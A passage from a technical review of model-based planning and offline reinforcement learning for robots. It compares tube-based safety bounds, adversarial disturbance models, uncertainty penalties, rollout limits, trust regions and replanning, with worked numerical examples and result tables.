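4. The planner linearizes the network around the planned path. A is the effect of a small change in the state, and B is the effect of a small change in the action. For an error at step j, the matrices Φˢ(k, j) and Φᵘ(k, j) describe the resulting deviations in state and action at step k, after feedback. They start from Φˢ(j+1, j) = E and follow Φˢ(k+1, j) = A·Φˢ(k, j) + B·Φᵘ(k, j). The errors' effects at step k, added together, form the tube.
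5. The safety limit becomes g(ζ) + η + τ ≤ 0. The extra margin τ is the sum over j of ‖∇g·Φˢ(k, j)‖, the furthest that the errors so far can push the state towards the limit.
6. The whole tube must also stay inside a region that contains about 90% of the calibration states.
7. The robot replans after every action, as in ordinary MPC.

In the one-dimensional example, the effects of a single error, which correspond to Φˢ, would be 0.1, 0.05, 0.025 and so on. Adding up the effects of all past errors gives the half-width of 0.2.

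Nath and colleagues tested SLS² in three simulated tasks. In Reacher, a two-joint arm must avoid a range of joint angles. In the cube task, an arm carries a cube to a target without raising the gripper above 9 centimeters, although the trained model is biased toward lifting it higher. In the rope task, two arms carry a rope over a bump. The table shows the percentage of trials in which the robot reached the goal without breaking the safety limit.

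| Planner | Reacher | Cube | Rope |
| --- | --- | --- | --- |
| SLS² | 100 | 94 | 89 |
| Without tubes | 97 | 28 | 61 |
| Without tubes or the in-domain region | 97 | 22 | 69 |
| Without any safety limits | 0 | 0 | 54 |

For the cube, the percentages correspond to 33 of 35 trials with tubes and 10 of 36 without, a difference too large to be chance. The in-domain region made little difference by itself, helping slightly with the cube and hurting slightly with the rope. On the rope task, SLS² was always safe but reached the goal less often than the planners without tubes (89% against 92%).

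The tubes added only about 4% to planning time in the cube task, but at 0.36 seconds per step, the planner is about seven times too slow to match the 20 actions per second in the recordings. The experiments on real arms used the basic planner, without tubes or safety limits.

It is less clear that the tubes were the right size. A planner that minimizes cost under a height limit tends to run close to the limit, where any margin would help. The study did not compare SLS² with a planner that aimed to stay below 8 centimeters. That comparison would show whether calibrated tubes do better than a margin chosen by hand.

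### What the SLS² guarantee leaves out

Nath and colleagues prove that, with at least a chosen probability, the real latent state stays inside the tube for the whole plan. The proof assumes that the errors in operation are exchangeable with those in the calibration data, which planning can break. It also assumes that the feedback works for the linearized network, and it includes no term for the difference between the network and its linearization.

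That difference can matter a great deal. Suppose the deviation in the one-dimensional example follows e⁺ = 0.5e + 0.5e² + w. The linear calculation still gives a half-width of 0.2, but the deviation can reach 0.28. If the extra term is e² instead of 0.5e², repeated errors of 0.1 push the deviation up without limit. Such problems are likely when a gripper touches an object, because the effect of an action changes abruptly at contact. A planner could widen its tubes to include a bound on the linearization error.

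The guarantee also covers only one plan, not a whole episode. In the cube task, each ten-step plan is allowed a 10% probability of failure, or 1% per step. Adding this up over 100 steps, the length of the longest recordings, gives an allowed failure probability of 100%. In the rope task, a single plan was allowed a 40% probability of failure, yet SLS² had no violations in 35 trials. Replanning and unnecessarily wide tubes may both have contributed. This result is still compatible with a true violation rate of up to about 8%.

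The classifier adds a separate risk because it may fail to recognize that a state inside the tube is unsafe. Its margin η is calibrated on randomly sampled unsafe images, but the planner searches for low-cost states that the classifier accepts, so it may find the unsafe ones that the classifier misses. The planner would then be exploiting errors in the safety limit instead of the dynamics, and wider tubes might not prevent this.

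### Training against an adversary

When the network is too complex for a worst-case formula, a developer can search for the worst prediction instead. RAMBO, which Marc Rigter, Bruno Lacerda and Nick Hawes published in 2022, did this for policies trained from recorded data. It alternates between training the policy to earn more reward in the model and changing the model's parameters to lower that reward while still fitting the recordings. Where data are plentiful, they largely determine the model's predictions. Elsewhere the model can become pessimistic, so the policy has less to gain from going there. RAMBO needs no separate estimate of uncertainty, but nothing ensures that its pessimistic predictions are physically possible.

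Seo and Bajcsy (2026), in *Modeling Latent Disturbances for Robust Decision-Making in World Models*, address this problem with LUCID. They leave the world model unchanged and train a second network, the adversary, to shift its predicted distribution over next latent states. The shifted distribution must stay within a set distance of the original and must rarely produce latent states unlike those in the training data. They set both thresholds by conformal prediction, using the largest score in each held-out trajectory. They simultaneously train a safety policy against the adversary, which approximately solves a robust Markov decision process in latent space.

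The distance is the Kullback–Leibler (KL) divergence, which for two bell curves with the same standard deviation σ is d²/(2σ²), where d is the distance between their centers. Over several independent dimensions, these terms add up. If the real outcome is typically off by one σ in each of 100 dimensions, the limit must be at least 50 to allow for it. The adversary can then use the whole limit in a single dimension and move the prediction by 10σ, far beyond any realistic error. This is partly why a limit on distance alone isn't enough in a large latent space.

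Seo and Bajcsy tested the method on a simulated car that must avoid a central obstacle, where they could compute the true set of unsafe states. In one version, the steering randomly reverses direction, and in the other, disturbances push the car sideways or along its path. The table gives the percentage of safe states that each method wrongly rejected and the percentage of unsafe states that it missed.

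| Method | Steering: safe rejected | Steering: unsafe missed | Position: safe rejected | Position: unsafe missed |
| --- | --- | --- | --- | --- |
| Average prediction, no adversary | 0.6 | 13.0 | 0.0 | 33.7 |
| LUCID | 3.7 | 4.6 | 2.3 | 6.6 |
| Half the KL limit | 1.1 | 13.6 | 0.1 | 27.1 |
| Twice the KL limit | 12.6 | 2.2 | 73.3 | 0.7 |
| No limit on unfamiliar states | 38.1 | 0.1 | 75.9 | 0.0 |

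Without the limit on unfamiliar states, the adversary exploits the model's errors much as a planner does, except that it looks for errors that make the predicted outcome worse than it would really be, so many safe states look dangerous. The results are also sensitive to calibration. With positional disturbances, doubling the KL limit raises the share of safe states rejected from 2% to 73%. Uncertainty estimates for learned models can easily be off by more than a factor of two, as the ensemble for the ANYmal robot was.

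In a harder simulation, a robot arm tilts one block so that another slides off it onto a third, with friction and mass changing between runs. A standard policy succeeded in 44% of runs and dropped or misplaced the block in 54%. When LUCID could override the policy's actions, successes rose to 73% and drops or misplacements fell to 19%. Overrides based on the model's average prediction hardly helped, with success in 45% of runs and a dropped or misplaced block in 54%. Sampling ten predictions and using the worst was not much better, because ten samples have less than a 10% chance of including a one-in-a-hundred outcome.

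The advantage remained when friction and mass were fixed, so that the uncertainty came from the camera's limited view and the model's errors. The success rate was then 60% with average predictions and 81% with LUCID. On a real robot arm that slides a fried egg from a spatula onto a plate, using LUCID to choose among a policy's proposed actions raised success from 35% to 70%. With only 20 trials per method, the size of that gain is uncertain.

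LUCID and SLS² fail in different ways. SLS² computes the largest deviation by a formula that is correct for the linearized network. LUCID's adversary finds a bad outcome by gradient search and may miss a worse one, making the plan look safer than it is, but it can handle a strongly nonlinear model and doesn't need a tube around a single path. The adversary also can't generate outcomes that the world model never learned to represent. None of the predictors trained for the block-pushing task could detect sliding on a slippery floor, and an adversary that makes small changes to their predictions would be unlikely to produce sliding.

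### When caution costs more than it saves

Even when the error bound is correct, robust design is not always better than certainty equivalence, which means planning as if the estimated model were exactly right. Theorists have compared the two approaches most closely for linear systems with a quadratic cost.

Dean and colleagues simulated a system with three states, each of which grows by about 1% per step if left alone. They estimated the model from short recordings, designed controllers from it and repeated the experiment 100 times. With 60 recordings of six steps each, the certainty-equivalent controller stabilized the real system in only about 80 of the 100 trials. When it succeeded, it often had a lower cost than the robust controllers. Its failures came without warning, whereas the robust method returns no solution if the error bound is too large.

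A version with a single state shows why certainty equivalence fails. Let x(t+1) = 1.01x(t) + u(t) + w(t), where w is random noise, and let the cost be the average of 0.001x² + u², as in the original test. Because this cost penalizes inputs much more heavily than the state, the best controller uses only small inputs, u = −0.042x, and multiplies the state by 0.968 at each step. If the engineer estimates the growth factor as 0.95 instead of 1.01, the state shrinks without any input in the model, so the certainty-equivalent controller is only u = −0.009x. The real state then grows by about 0.1% per step.

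A robust designer who knows that the estimate may be off by 0.06 would minimize the highest cost across all factors between 0.89 and 1.01. Here the cost is always highest when growth is fastest, so the robust controller is the one that works best for a factor of 1.01. The table shows how far each controller's cost exceeds the lowest possible cost when the true factor is 1.01.

| Possible error | Estimated factor | Certainty equivalence | Robust design |
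| --- | --- | --- | --- |
| 0.06 | 0.95 | unstable | 0% |
| 0.06 | 1.01 | 0% | 95% |
| 0.06 | 1.07 | 95% | 240% |
| 0.005 | 1.005 | 1.7% | 0% |
| 0.005 | 1.01 | 0% | 1.4% |
| 0.005 | 1.015 | 1.4% | 5.1% |

Robust design protects against instability when the error is the larger one, but it nearly doubles the cost if the estimate is right. The smaller error poses no danger of instability, and the robust controller's caution then brings little benefit.

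*Certainty Equivalence is Efficient for Linear Quadratic Control* (Mania, Tu and Recht, 2019) proves the general result that if the estimates are off by at most ε, and ε is small enough, the extra cost of certainty equivalence is at most a constant times ε². This is because the cost is flat around its minimum, so a slightly wrong controller raises it very little. In the one-state system, reducing an underestimate from 0.01 to 0.005 lowers the extra cost from 7.3% to 1.7%. Dean and colleagues had guaranteed only that the extra cost of their robust controller shrinks in proportion to ε. Since ε usually shrinks as 1/√N, where N is the number of recordings, the bound for certainty equivalence shrinks as 1/N and the bound for the robust controller as 1/√N.

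The robust guarantee, however, holds for much larger model errors. Mania and colleagues conclude that robustness matters when uncertainty is moderate and that certainty equivalence does better once the model is accurate.

Part of the difference in rates came from the proof. Fujinami, Lee and colleagues (2025), in *Domain Randomization is Sample Efficient for Linear Quadratic Control*, showed that the extra cost of a robust controller can also shrink as 1/N. Their robust method minimizes the largest gap, across the systems in the set, between its cost and the best possible cost for that system. The bound on its extra cost is still larger than the bound for certainty equivalence, by a factor that can approach the number of unknown parameters. They suspect that this factor is unavoidable, and their experiments support this, but they have not proved it.

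Fujinami and colleagues also analyze domain randomization, which chooses the controller with the lowest average cost over many plausible models. With a suitable choice of models, its extra cost shrinks at the same rate as that of certainty equivalence as data increase. Their experiments suggest that it needs less data to start working than certainty equivalence does, but more than robust design does. It is easier to extend to neural networks because it requires only rollouts and gradients, while exact robust design is computationally difficult even for linear systems. But a controller with a low average cost can still fail disastrously in rare cases, as happened with the robot on the wet floor.

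A compromise is to require robustness only where failure would be serious. Dean and colleagues tried a controller that had to keep every system in the set stable but otherwise minimized the cost predicted by the estimated model. It performed nearly ten times better than the one that also minimized a bound on the worst-case cost. Mania and colleagues explain that once the errors are small, the stability requirement no longer restricts the design, and the controller becomes the certainty-equivalent one. SLS² similarly applies its tubes to the safety limits and mainly uses the predicted path to measure progress towards the goal.

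The case for certainty equivalence is weaker for neural world models. In a linear system, data from one part of the state space are enough to estimate the dynamics everywhere, so ε shrinks for all plans. A neural network can stay badly wrong away from its training data, so a planner that searches freely can still reach states where the model has large errors, even with millions of recordings.

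## Keeping the planner where the model is reliable

An engineer can also forbid or discourage plans that lead where the model is likely to be wrong. The planner then gives up some good plans in exchange for smaller errors. Arumugam, Abel and colleagues (2018), in *Mitigating Planner Overfitting in Model-Based Reinforcement Learning*, express this exchange in one inequality. Let V(π) be the real value of a policy π and V̂(π) its value in the model. Let π* be the best policy of all, ρ the best policy in a restricted set R, and ρ̂ the policy in R with the highest value in the model. Then

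V(π*) − V(ρ̂) ≤ [V(π*) − V(ρ)] + 2 · max over π in R of |V(π) − V̂(π)|.

The term in brackets is the difference in value between the best policy overall and the best one the restriction allows. The other term is twice the largest error, as in the bound for a single choice of plan, but it counts only the policies the planner may still choose. Suppose the best policy is worth 100 and the model's estimates for some policies are off by 30, so an unrestricted planner could lose up to 60. If a restriction leaves a best policy worth 90 and no error above 5, the planner can lose at most 10 + 2 × 5 = 20. Tightening the restriction further would lower the value of the best remaining policy, while reducing the largest error by at most 5.

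Most of the basic restrictions date from 2015 to 2020. Current systems still use them, often in combination.

### Penalizing uncertain predictions

In offline reinforcement learning, a policy learns entirely from recordings and never gets to try anything on the real system, so nothing corrects the model's errors during training. Yu, Thomas and colleagues (2020), in *MOPO*, train the policy inside the model but lower each reward r to

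r̃(s, a) = r(s, a) − λ·u(s, a),

where u estimates the model's error and λ sets the weight of the penalty. Let J be a policy's real return, J̃ its penalized return in the model, and P the total penalty it collects there. If u never understates the error and λ is large enough, the return in the model before the penalty differs from J by at most P. For the policy π̂ with the highest penalized return, and any other policy π,

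J(π̂) ≥ J̃(π̂) ≥ J̃(π) ≥ J(π) − 2P(π).

If one policy has a predicted return of 60 and a penalty of 5, and another has a predicted return of 80 and a penalty of 25, the chosen policy is sure to return at least 50. It may still depart from the recorded behavior where the predicted gain exceeds the penalty.

Theory requires a very large λ. If rewards lie between 0 and 1, the discount is 0.99 and u is the share of probability that the model assigns to the wrong next states, λ must be 99, because a wrong next state can eliminate the whole future return. An error of 1% then cancels almost all of the maximum reward for a step. Yu and colleagues instead tune λ, and for u they use the largest standard deviation that any network in an ensemble predicts. They acknowledge that this estimate has no guarantee. A larger λ can correct an estimate that is too small by the same factor everywhere, but no λ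 helps if the estimate is as low on an unfamiliar slippery floor as on familiar ground.

In one test, the recordings showed a simulated cheetah running, but the new reward was for jumping as well as running. The best recorded run scored 1,809 under this reward. MOPO reached 4,017, and the same method without ensemble penalties reached 2,971, so the penalty did not limit the policy to imitating the recordings. MOPO did much worse than plain imitation on recordings of a one-legged hopper that were half expert and half mediocre, scoring 24 against 112 on a scale where an expert scores 100. Part of that shortfall may come from the version of the method or of the data, since *The Edge-of-Reach Problem in Offline Model-Based Reinforcement Learning* (Sims, Lu and colleagues, 2024) lists a score of 82 for MOPO on the same kind of recordings.

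*Reinforcement Learning based control of Cancer Chemotherapy treatments* (2026) uses MOPO's penalty and repeats the complaint, remarking that the method often fails to recover expert performance present in the data. *Uncertainty-Aware Robotic World Model Makes Offline Model-Based Reinforcement Learning Work* (2025) combines the penalty with PPO, a standard method for training policies in small steps, and applies the result to real robots.

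### Ending the rollout where the model is unknown

In *MOReL*, Kidambi, Netrapalli and colleagues (2020) train four models and measure the largest disagreement between any two. If it exceeds a threshold for some state and action, the rollout moves to an artificial state called HALT, where the agent stays forever and receives a large negative reward. This ends a plan at its first uncertain step, whereas a plan under MOPO's penalty can cross a few uncertain states to reach a large reward.

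Without this safeguard, training in the model worked well at first. But on three of four simulated robots, the real return could fall quickly after a few hundred updates, as the policy came to depend on the model's errors. With the HALT state, the real return rose almost steadily, and the return in the model never exceeded it by much.

The reward lost by keeping the planner out of the unknown region depends on how soon the best policy would enter it. With rewards between −1 and 1 and a discount factor of 0.99, the region adds at most 200 × 0.99^T to the loss, where T is the step at which the best policy first enters the region. This bound is 181 for T = 10, out of a possible 200, and only 1.3 for T = 500.

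*Manifold-Constrained Energy-Based Transition Models for Offline Reinforcement Learning* (2026) also ends rollouts in unreliable regions, but with a reward of zero from then on. This deters the agent only if continuing would bring a total reward above zero. Suppose every step gives a reward of −1 and the goal is 20 steps away. A plan that enters the unknown region after three steps totals −3 instead of −20, so the planner has a reason to go there. MOReL's negative reward avoids this if the penalty is large enough. The in-domain region of SLS² is also a hard limit, but it doesn't involve the reward.

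### Shorter rollouts and lower discounts

Unlike the two methods above, limiting the length of rollouts does not require an estimate of the model's uncertainty. In model-based policy optimization (MBPO), Janner and colleagues replace a few long rollouts from the start of a task with many short ones from states that the real system has visited. Five-step rollouts can then cover every stage of a 1,000-step task without being long enough for errors to build up much. A learned value function estimates the return beyond the end of each rollout.

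Their analysis bounds the gap between the return estimated this way and the real one. With γ for the discount, r_max for the largest reward and k for the rollout length, the bound simplifies to

2r_max · [γ^k·ε_π/(1 − γ)² + k·ε_m/(1 − γ)].

Here ε_π measures how far the new policy's action probabilities differ from those of the policy that collected the data, and ε_m is the model's error per step on states that the new policy visits. Longer rollouts follow the new policy for more steps, which shrinks the left term, but they accumulate more model error. With γ = 0.99, the best rollout length k is about zero if ε_m equals ε_π, 11 if ε_m is 0.9 times ε_π, and 70 if ε_m is half of ε_π. The model is therefore worth using only if its error is smaller than the change in the policy.

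On the one-legged hopper, MBPO did best when its rollouts lengthened from 1 step to 15 during training, though a fixed length of 1 gave much of the benefit. The model was accurate enough for rollouts of 200 steps, but these gave worse policies, and at 500 steps the predictions were too inaccurate for effective learning. With short rollouts, returns in the model tended to be lower than real ones, whereas exploitation would make them higher. However, MBPO kept collecting real data, which could correct errors that an offline method would keep.

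A planner that searches at decision time has to start from the robot's current state, so a short horizon can leave the goal out of reach. *The Planning Limits of Latent World Models* tests this on sixteen simulated manipulation tasks by replacing the world model with the simulator. Even with perfect predictions, a planner that looked five steps ahead failed when its target was well beyond those five steps.

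In 2015, Nan Jiang and colleagues proposed a gentler limit, planning with a lower discount factor than the task really has. A reward of 2 that arrives in 30 steps is worth 1.48 now at a discount factor of 0.99 but only 0.43 at 0.95, so at 0.95 the planner prefers an immediate reward of 1. Fewer policies can be optimal at a low discount factor, which leaves the planner fewer ways to fit the model's errors.

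Arumugam and colleagues repeated the experiment on random systems with ten states and a true discount of 0.99. They fitted each model to between 5 and 50 short recordings. An intermediate discount gave the best real performance, and the best value rose as the data increased. The theoretical bound doesn't help in choosing the discount, because on these systems it is lowest at a discount of zero with fewer than 50,000 samples of each transition. They found nearly the same pattern when they made the planned policy act at random part of the time, probably because randomness makes exploits unreliable, as in the Doom experiment.

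A lower discount factor gives less weight to all distant predictions, even where the model is accurate, and does nothing about an error in the next step.

### Staying close to recorded behavior

Planners in current world models more often restrict the actions directly, by searching near those in the recordings. TD-MPC2 adds a learned policy to its sampling-based search, according to the survey *Physical AI* (2026). *Exploring Temporal Context-Aware Physical Grounding in Latent World Models* (2026) similarly uses a diffusion policy, a network that turns random noise into action sequences resembling the recorded ones, and mixes new sequences from it into every round of CEM. In *Rethinking Actions*, Yang, Ai and colleagues (2026) predict how an expert would continue the actions taken so far and start the search around that prediction. Their planner averaged an 87% success rate across five simulated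 tasks.

*Back on Track* (Crosby, Wang and colleagues, 2026) uses a planner to help an existing robot policy that cannot be retrained. When the policy stops making progress, the planner takes the policy's next ten actions and searches over variations on them. Each plan consists of 60 numbers, six per action. Independent noise on all 60 would produce jerky movements, so Crosby and colleagues measured how the numbers vary together in the recordings. Thirteen directions account for 98% of the variation, and the planner samples only along these, at 0.6 times their recorded spread. It does not change the policy's gripper commands.

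Over 3,000 simulated trials, this raised the success rate from 72.6% to 81.5%. The planner succeeded in 369 trials that the policy alone would have failed, and failed in 102 that the policy would have completed. On four of the tasks, the success rate was 80.9%, compared with 76.2% with ordinary smooth noise. That comparison supports basing the variations on the recordings, but it doesn't test whether starting from the policy's own actions helps. When a real robot arm had to open a lunchbox, the success rate rose from 40% over 120 trials to 60% over 50 trials.

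Crosby and colleagues acknowledge that their sampling reduces exploitation without eliminating it. On one task, the model predicted successful grasps of a thin wine bottle when the gripper actually missed, and the robot sometimes knocked the bottle over. Sommer and Schilling argue that better search cannot fix imagined grasps of this kind, so they retrained their model. The actions leading to a near miss look almost the same as those leading to a grasp, so a rule that permits only familiar actions permits both.

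Another such error arises when the model's predictions depend little on the actions. *Hallucination in World Models is Predictable and Preventable* (2026) suggests checking for this by shuffling the actions among several rollouts and measuring the prediction error again. If the error hardly rises, the predictions give the planner little basis for choosing between two actions, even when both are familiar.

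Starting near recorded behavior also doesn't ensure that the search stays there, because CEM moves its distribution in every round. *A Plan or an Adversarial Example?* (2026) ran CEM for 30 rounds on published world models and executed the current plan after each round. In some cases, the search turned a plan that worked into one that failed despite its low predicted cost. Neither the size of a plan's largest action nor its share of out-of-range actions reliably distinguished failures from successes. Because extra rounds can make a plan worse, the number of rounds is also a setting to tune.

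A penalty on unfamiliar actions applies throughout the search. *LePlanner* (2026) trains a network to produce plans inside a frozen world model. Another network, fitted to the recordings, estimates how likely each block of actions is in the current situation. Only blocks that are too unlikely incur a penalty, so the planner does not have to imitate any particular recording.

Dreamer 4, published in 2025 by Danijar Hafner and colleagues at Google DeepMind, keeps its policy close to recorded play throughout training. It first learns a world model and an imitation policy from videos of people playing Minecraft. It then improves the policy inside the world model, with a penalty for departing from the imitation policy. Obtaining diamonds in the game takes more than 20,000 mouse and keyboard actions. Dreamer 4 was the first agent to do it by learning from recordings alone, though it succeeded in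 fewer than one in a hundred episodes.

A simplified version shows how such a penalty works. Let π₀(a) be the chance that the imitation policy takes action a, and A(a) the predicted advantage of that action. If the penalty is β times the KL divergence between the two policies, the best policy chooses a with a probability proportional to

π₀(a)·exp(A(a)/β).

Suppose people take some action 1% of the time, and the model wrongly gives it an advantage of 2 over the usual one. With β = 1, the new policy takes it 7% of the time. With β = 0.2, the new policy takes it more than 99% of the time, so the penalty offers almost no protection. An action that nobody took keeps zero probability at any β, even if it is the best one.

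### Limits on actions and on changes in them

The simplest restriction caps the size of each action. V-JEPA 2-AC, which Meta released in 2025, uses CEM to plan robot arm movements and limits each move of the gripper to about 13 centimeters, because larger moves are unusual in its training data. The cap needs no estimate of uncertainty, but it applies only to single actions, so several permitted moves in the same direction can still take the arm to a position that the training data covers poorly.

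Engineers who use MPC normally limit how fast an input may change, partly because real valves and motors can't change instantly and partly because they don't fully trust the model. A rate limit sets a maximum change per step. A move penalty, or input move suppression, adds p·(Δu)² to the objective for a change Δu.

Suppose an output has to rise by 1. The model predicts that each unit of input raises it by 0.2, but the true figure is 1. An unrestricted controller would add 5 units, and the output would rise by 5. With a move penalty, the controller minimizes

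(1 − 0.2Δu)² + p(Δu)², which gives Δu = 0.2/(0.04 + p).

With p = 0.36, the controller adds 0.5 units. The output rises by 0.5, which the controller can measure before it moves again. A rate limit of 0.5 would produce the same first move, but the two differ when the remaining gap is small. If the output only has to rise by 0.1, the penalty cuts the move from 0.5 to 0.05, whereas the rate limit allows the full 0.5 and the output overshoots. Neither prevents the input from drifting slowly to an extreme, since ten steps of 0.5 add up to 5.

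Every restriction has a main setting, and the table lists signs that an engineer has chosen it badly. Some of these signs appear only in runs on the real system or in a trusted simulator.

| Restriction | Setting | Sign that it is too loose | Sign that it is too tight |
| --- | --- | --- | --- |
| Uncertainty penalty | Weight λ | Penalized return in the model exceeds real return | Policy does worse than the recorded behavior |
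| HALT state | Disagreement threshold | Real return falls as training continues | Most rollouts end within a few steps |
| Short rollouts | Length k | Last predictions no longer match recordings | Goal lies beyond every rollout, or learned values exceed any possible return |
| Lower discount | Planning discount | Plans rely on distant rewards that never arrive | Agent takes small early rewards and misses larger ones |
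| Recorded behavior | Spread of proposals, or weight β | More search improves predictions but worsens results | New plans repeat the old policy's failures |
| Action cap or rate limit | Largest action or change | Moves are larger than those in the data | Robot moves at the limit and runs out of time |

### Trust regions

An engineer usually fixes these settings in advance. In numerical optimization, a trust region adjusts its own size by checking the model against reality. The optimizer searches only within a radius of the current point, tries the result, and computes

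ratio = actual improvement / predicted improvement.

A common rule cuts the radius to a quarter if the ratio is below 0.25, and doubles it if the ratio is above 0.75 and the step reached the edge of the region. If the result got worse, the optimizer also returns to the previous point.

Let x be a change in the speed at which a robot pushes a box. The model predicts a cost of 10 − 4x + 0.5x², while the real cost, which the planner cannot access, is 10 − 4x + 2.25x². Without a trust region, the planner would choose x = 4, with a predicted cost of 2 and a real cost of 30. With an initial radius of 2, the search proceeds as follows.

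1. The best permitted change is x = 2. The predicted cost is 4, an improvement of 6, but the real run costs 11. The ratio is −1/6, so the robot goes back to x = 0 and the radius shrinks to 0.5.
2. The best permitted change is now x = 0.5. The predicted cost is 8.13, an improvement of 1.88, and the real cost is 8.56, an improvement of 1.44. The ratio is 0.77, so the robot keeps the new speed and the radius doubles to 1.

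The lowest possible real cost is 8.22, at x = 0.89, so two trials have brought the robot fairly close. This works because the model has the right slope at the starting point, which makes its predictions accurate for small steps. If the slope had the wrong sign, every step would fail and the radius would shrink towards zero, so the robot would stop improving but do little harm.

The ratio depends on real trials, which are noisy. If the cost varies between runs with a standard deviation of 1, a single comparison at the smaller step gives a ratio that is typically off by 0.75, too inaccurate to use. Averaging 25 runs at each speed reduces the typical error to 0.15. Offline methods can't compute the ratio.

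PPO also keeps each update within a small region around the current policy, which is why *Uncertainty-Aware Robotic World Model Makes Offline Model-Based Reinforcement Learning Work* describes it as trust-region optimization. When the policy is trained inside a world model, however, its improvement is only predicted. Many small updates can move the policy far from the data without any real test, so the protection against model exploitation has to come from the uncertainty penalty.

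### Improvement beyond the data

MOPO's jumping cheetah shows that a restricted planner can still find the new behaviors that make planning worthwhile if its model generalizes well. When the model doesn't generalize well, the recordings may lack the necessary information. Kidambi and colleagues prove that if the best policy uses transitions missing from the data, every offline method must do badly in some environments. For example, if a robot has never taken the left corridor, its recordings are the same whether the corridor is a shortcut or ends in a staircase.

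MOReL's performance depends heavily on the data it learns from. On a simulated four-legged robot, it reached a return of 3,663 with recordings from a partly trained policy, but 1,001 with the same amount of data from random movement. Letting the planner go where the model is unreliable would not supply the experience missing from the random data.

### Failure with a perfect model

Sims and colleagues raise a different objection, that uncertainty penalties work for a reason their inventors did not intend. They replaced the learned model in these methods with the true simulator, which has zero uncertainty. This removes the penalty, so performance should have improved. The table gives results for recordings of moderately skilled behavior, where 100 is an expert's score. MOBILE was then the best penalty-based method, and RAVL is Sims and colleagues' proposed alternative.

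| Simulated robot | MOBILE, learned model | MOBILE, true dynamics | RAVL, learned model | RAVL, true dynamics |
| --- | --- | --- | --- | --- |
| HalfCheetah | 74.6 | 72.2 | 78.7 | 76.4 |
| Hopper | 106.6 | 17.2 | 90.6 | 101.6 |
| Walker2d | 87.7 | 7.2 | 86.3 | 101.2 |

The cause lies in the short rollouts. Training updates the value of each state from the value of the next one:

Q(s, a) ← r + γ·Q(s′, a′).

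Some states are so far from the recordings that a rollout can reach them only on its last step. Sims and colleagues call these edge-of-reach states. They appear in the updates as s′ but never as s, so training uses their values without correcting them. If the network assigns such a state a value of 50 when its true value is 10, the states before it also look valuable, and the policy learns to move toward it.

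Two findings make this explanation convincing. The learned values exploded to a level that would have required rewards of about 100 million per step, but the rewards in the rollouts stayed below 10, so false rewards from the model can't have been the cause. In a simple two-dimensional environment, correcting the values of just 0.4% of states restored learning.

The paper's statement that existing methods "completely fail" is too strong, since performance on HalfCheetah barely dropped with two of its three sets of recordings. The result also doesn't show that restriction is unnecessary. RAVL trains several value networks and uses the lowest of their estimates in each update. Their estimates differ most for edge-of-reach states, so those states receive low values. RAVL is therefore also pessimistic, but about values instead of dynamics. Sims and colleagues note that learned models are very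 accurate on these benchmarks and that a harder environment may need both kinds of pessimism. Errors in learned values at edge-of-reach states can affect TD-MPC2 and other planners that estimate the return beyond the horizon, but not planners that score rollouts only by predicted distance to a goal.

### Planning without pessimism

*Long-Horizon Model-Based Offline Reinforcement Learning Without Explicit Conservatism* drops the penalties altogether. Its method, NEUBAY, uses rollouts of 64 to 512 steps. Longer rollouts give less weight to the learned value at the end, where overestimates tend to arise. At a discount of 0.99, that weight is 0.95 after 5 steps, 0.53 after 64 and 0.006 after 512. Janner and colleagues had found 200-step rollouts harmful, but NEUBAY limits compounding error with a normalization layer and stops each rollout when the ensemble's disagreement becomes too large.

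NEUBAY treats its 100 models as 100 possible worlds and trains an agent with a memory to do well on average across them. The agent can learn to try something, observe the result and adapt. The paper illustrates the value of this with an example of two slot machines. The recordings cover only one, which pays out half the time, and a penalty on uncertainty makes an agent play that machine forever.

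Suppose an agent instead tries the unknown machine ten times in 100 plays and then settles on the better one. If the unknown machine pays 90% of the time, the agent wins about 90 times instead of 50. If it pays 10% of the time, the agent wins about 46 times. Trying the machine therefore risks 4 wins for a possible gain of 40.

Across 33 datasets, NEUBAY performed about as well as the leading pessimistic methods and beat the best previous results on 7. It did best on datasets of poor behavior, where staying close to the data helps least, and on datasets of medium quality with moderate coverage.

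NEUBAY still restricts the model's use by ending rollouts when the ensemble's disagreement reaches a threshold. It then uses the learned value function to estimate the remaining return, whereas MOReL penalizes the agent. The agent can't learn to adapt to anything missing from all 100 models, such as a slippery floor.

The slot machine example also understates the risk of exploration, because a bad play loses one win at most. A warehouse robot that tries an unfamiliar grip on a cardboard box may lose only a few seconds, so the average over possible worlds is a reasonable guide. A car that tries an unfamiliar way of braking may crash, so its planner has good reason to give up some average performance and avoid the maneuver until someone has tested it safely.

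## Correcting the plan with measurements

A restricted planner still chooses its first action before the result can be measured. After the robot acts, ordinary MPC uses the new measurement only as the starting point for the next plan. But the difference between the measurement and the last prediction is the model's error, and process engineers have long used that error to correct later predictions.

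### What replanning corrects

Suppose a boat has to hold a position 10 meters from a pier. The planner's model is x⁺ = x + u, where x is the boat's distance from the pier and u is the distance the motor moves it in one step, but a current that the model leaves out adds 0.2 meters per step. With a fixed plan, the boat drifts 10 meters in 50 steps. If the planner replans at every step, it chooses u = 10 − x and the boat ends each step at 10.2 meters. Replanning keeps the drift from adding up, but the 0.2-meter error remains for as long as the current lasts.

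Replanning also helps little when the planning horizon is too short. In *The Planning Limits of Latent World Models*, planning with a five-step rollout succeeded in 23% of episodes when the planner saw only the first image, and in 30% when it observed and replanned after every step. With a thirty-step rollout, which was long enough to reach the goal, observing and replanning after every step raised success from 36% to 52%.

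Poor search is easier to repair. On the two navigation tasks that Yin and colleagues studied, the standard CEM planner failed in 179 of 600 episodes after its first plan, but in only 33 after two more rounds of planning. On Push-T, one model's failures fell only from 23 to 19 out of 150. Replanning can also hide a bad model, and *Do Latent World Models Really Select the Right Actions?* (2026) points out that a planner may succeed often even when it ranks actions badly.

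In *Replanning in Planar Pushing with Learned Dynamics*, Zhang, Liu and colleagues (2026) tried to separate these effects on an easier version of Push-T. Their model is a group of three small networks that directly predict the positions of the pusher and the block. Over ten training runs, the planner completed an average of 33.7 of 64 tasks when it replanned at every step and 16.8 when it replanned every four steps.

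However, replanning four times as often also means searching four times as much. When the slower planner matched that computation by running eight rounds of search per plan instead of two, it completed 34.2 tasks. With the exact simulator in place of the learned model, the planner completed 60 tasks when replanning at every step and 42 when replanning every four steps, a similar drop although there was no prediction error to correct. Much of the benefit therefore seems to come from searching again. The result depends on how the slower planner uses the extra computation, since it completed only 23.5 tasks with more candidates instead of more rounds. Nobody tested replanning at every step with eight rounds of search.

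Zhang and colleagues then made the simulated tabletop more slippery without retraining the model. The table shows the number of tasks completed out of 64.

| Distance the block coasts | Exact simulator, every step | Learned model, every step | Learned model, every four steps |
| --- | --- | --- | --- |
| 4.6 pixels (as in training) | 60 | 33.7 | 16.8 |
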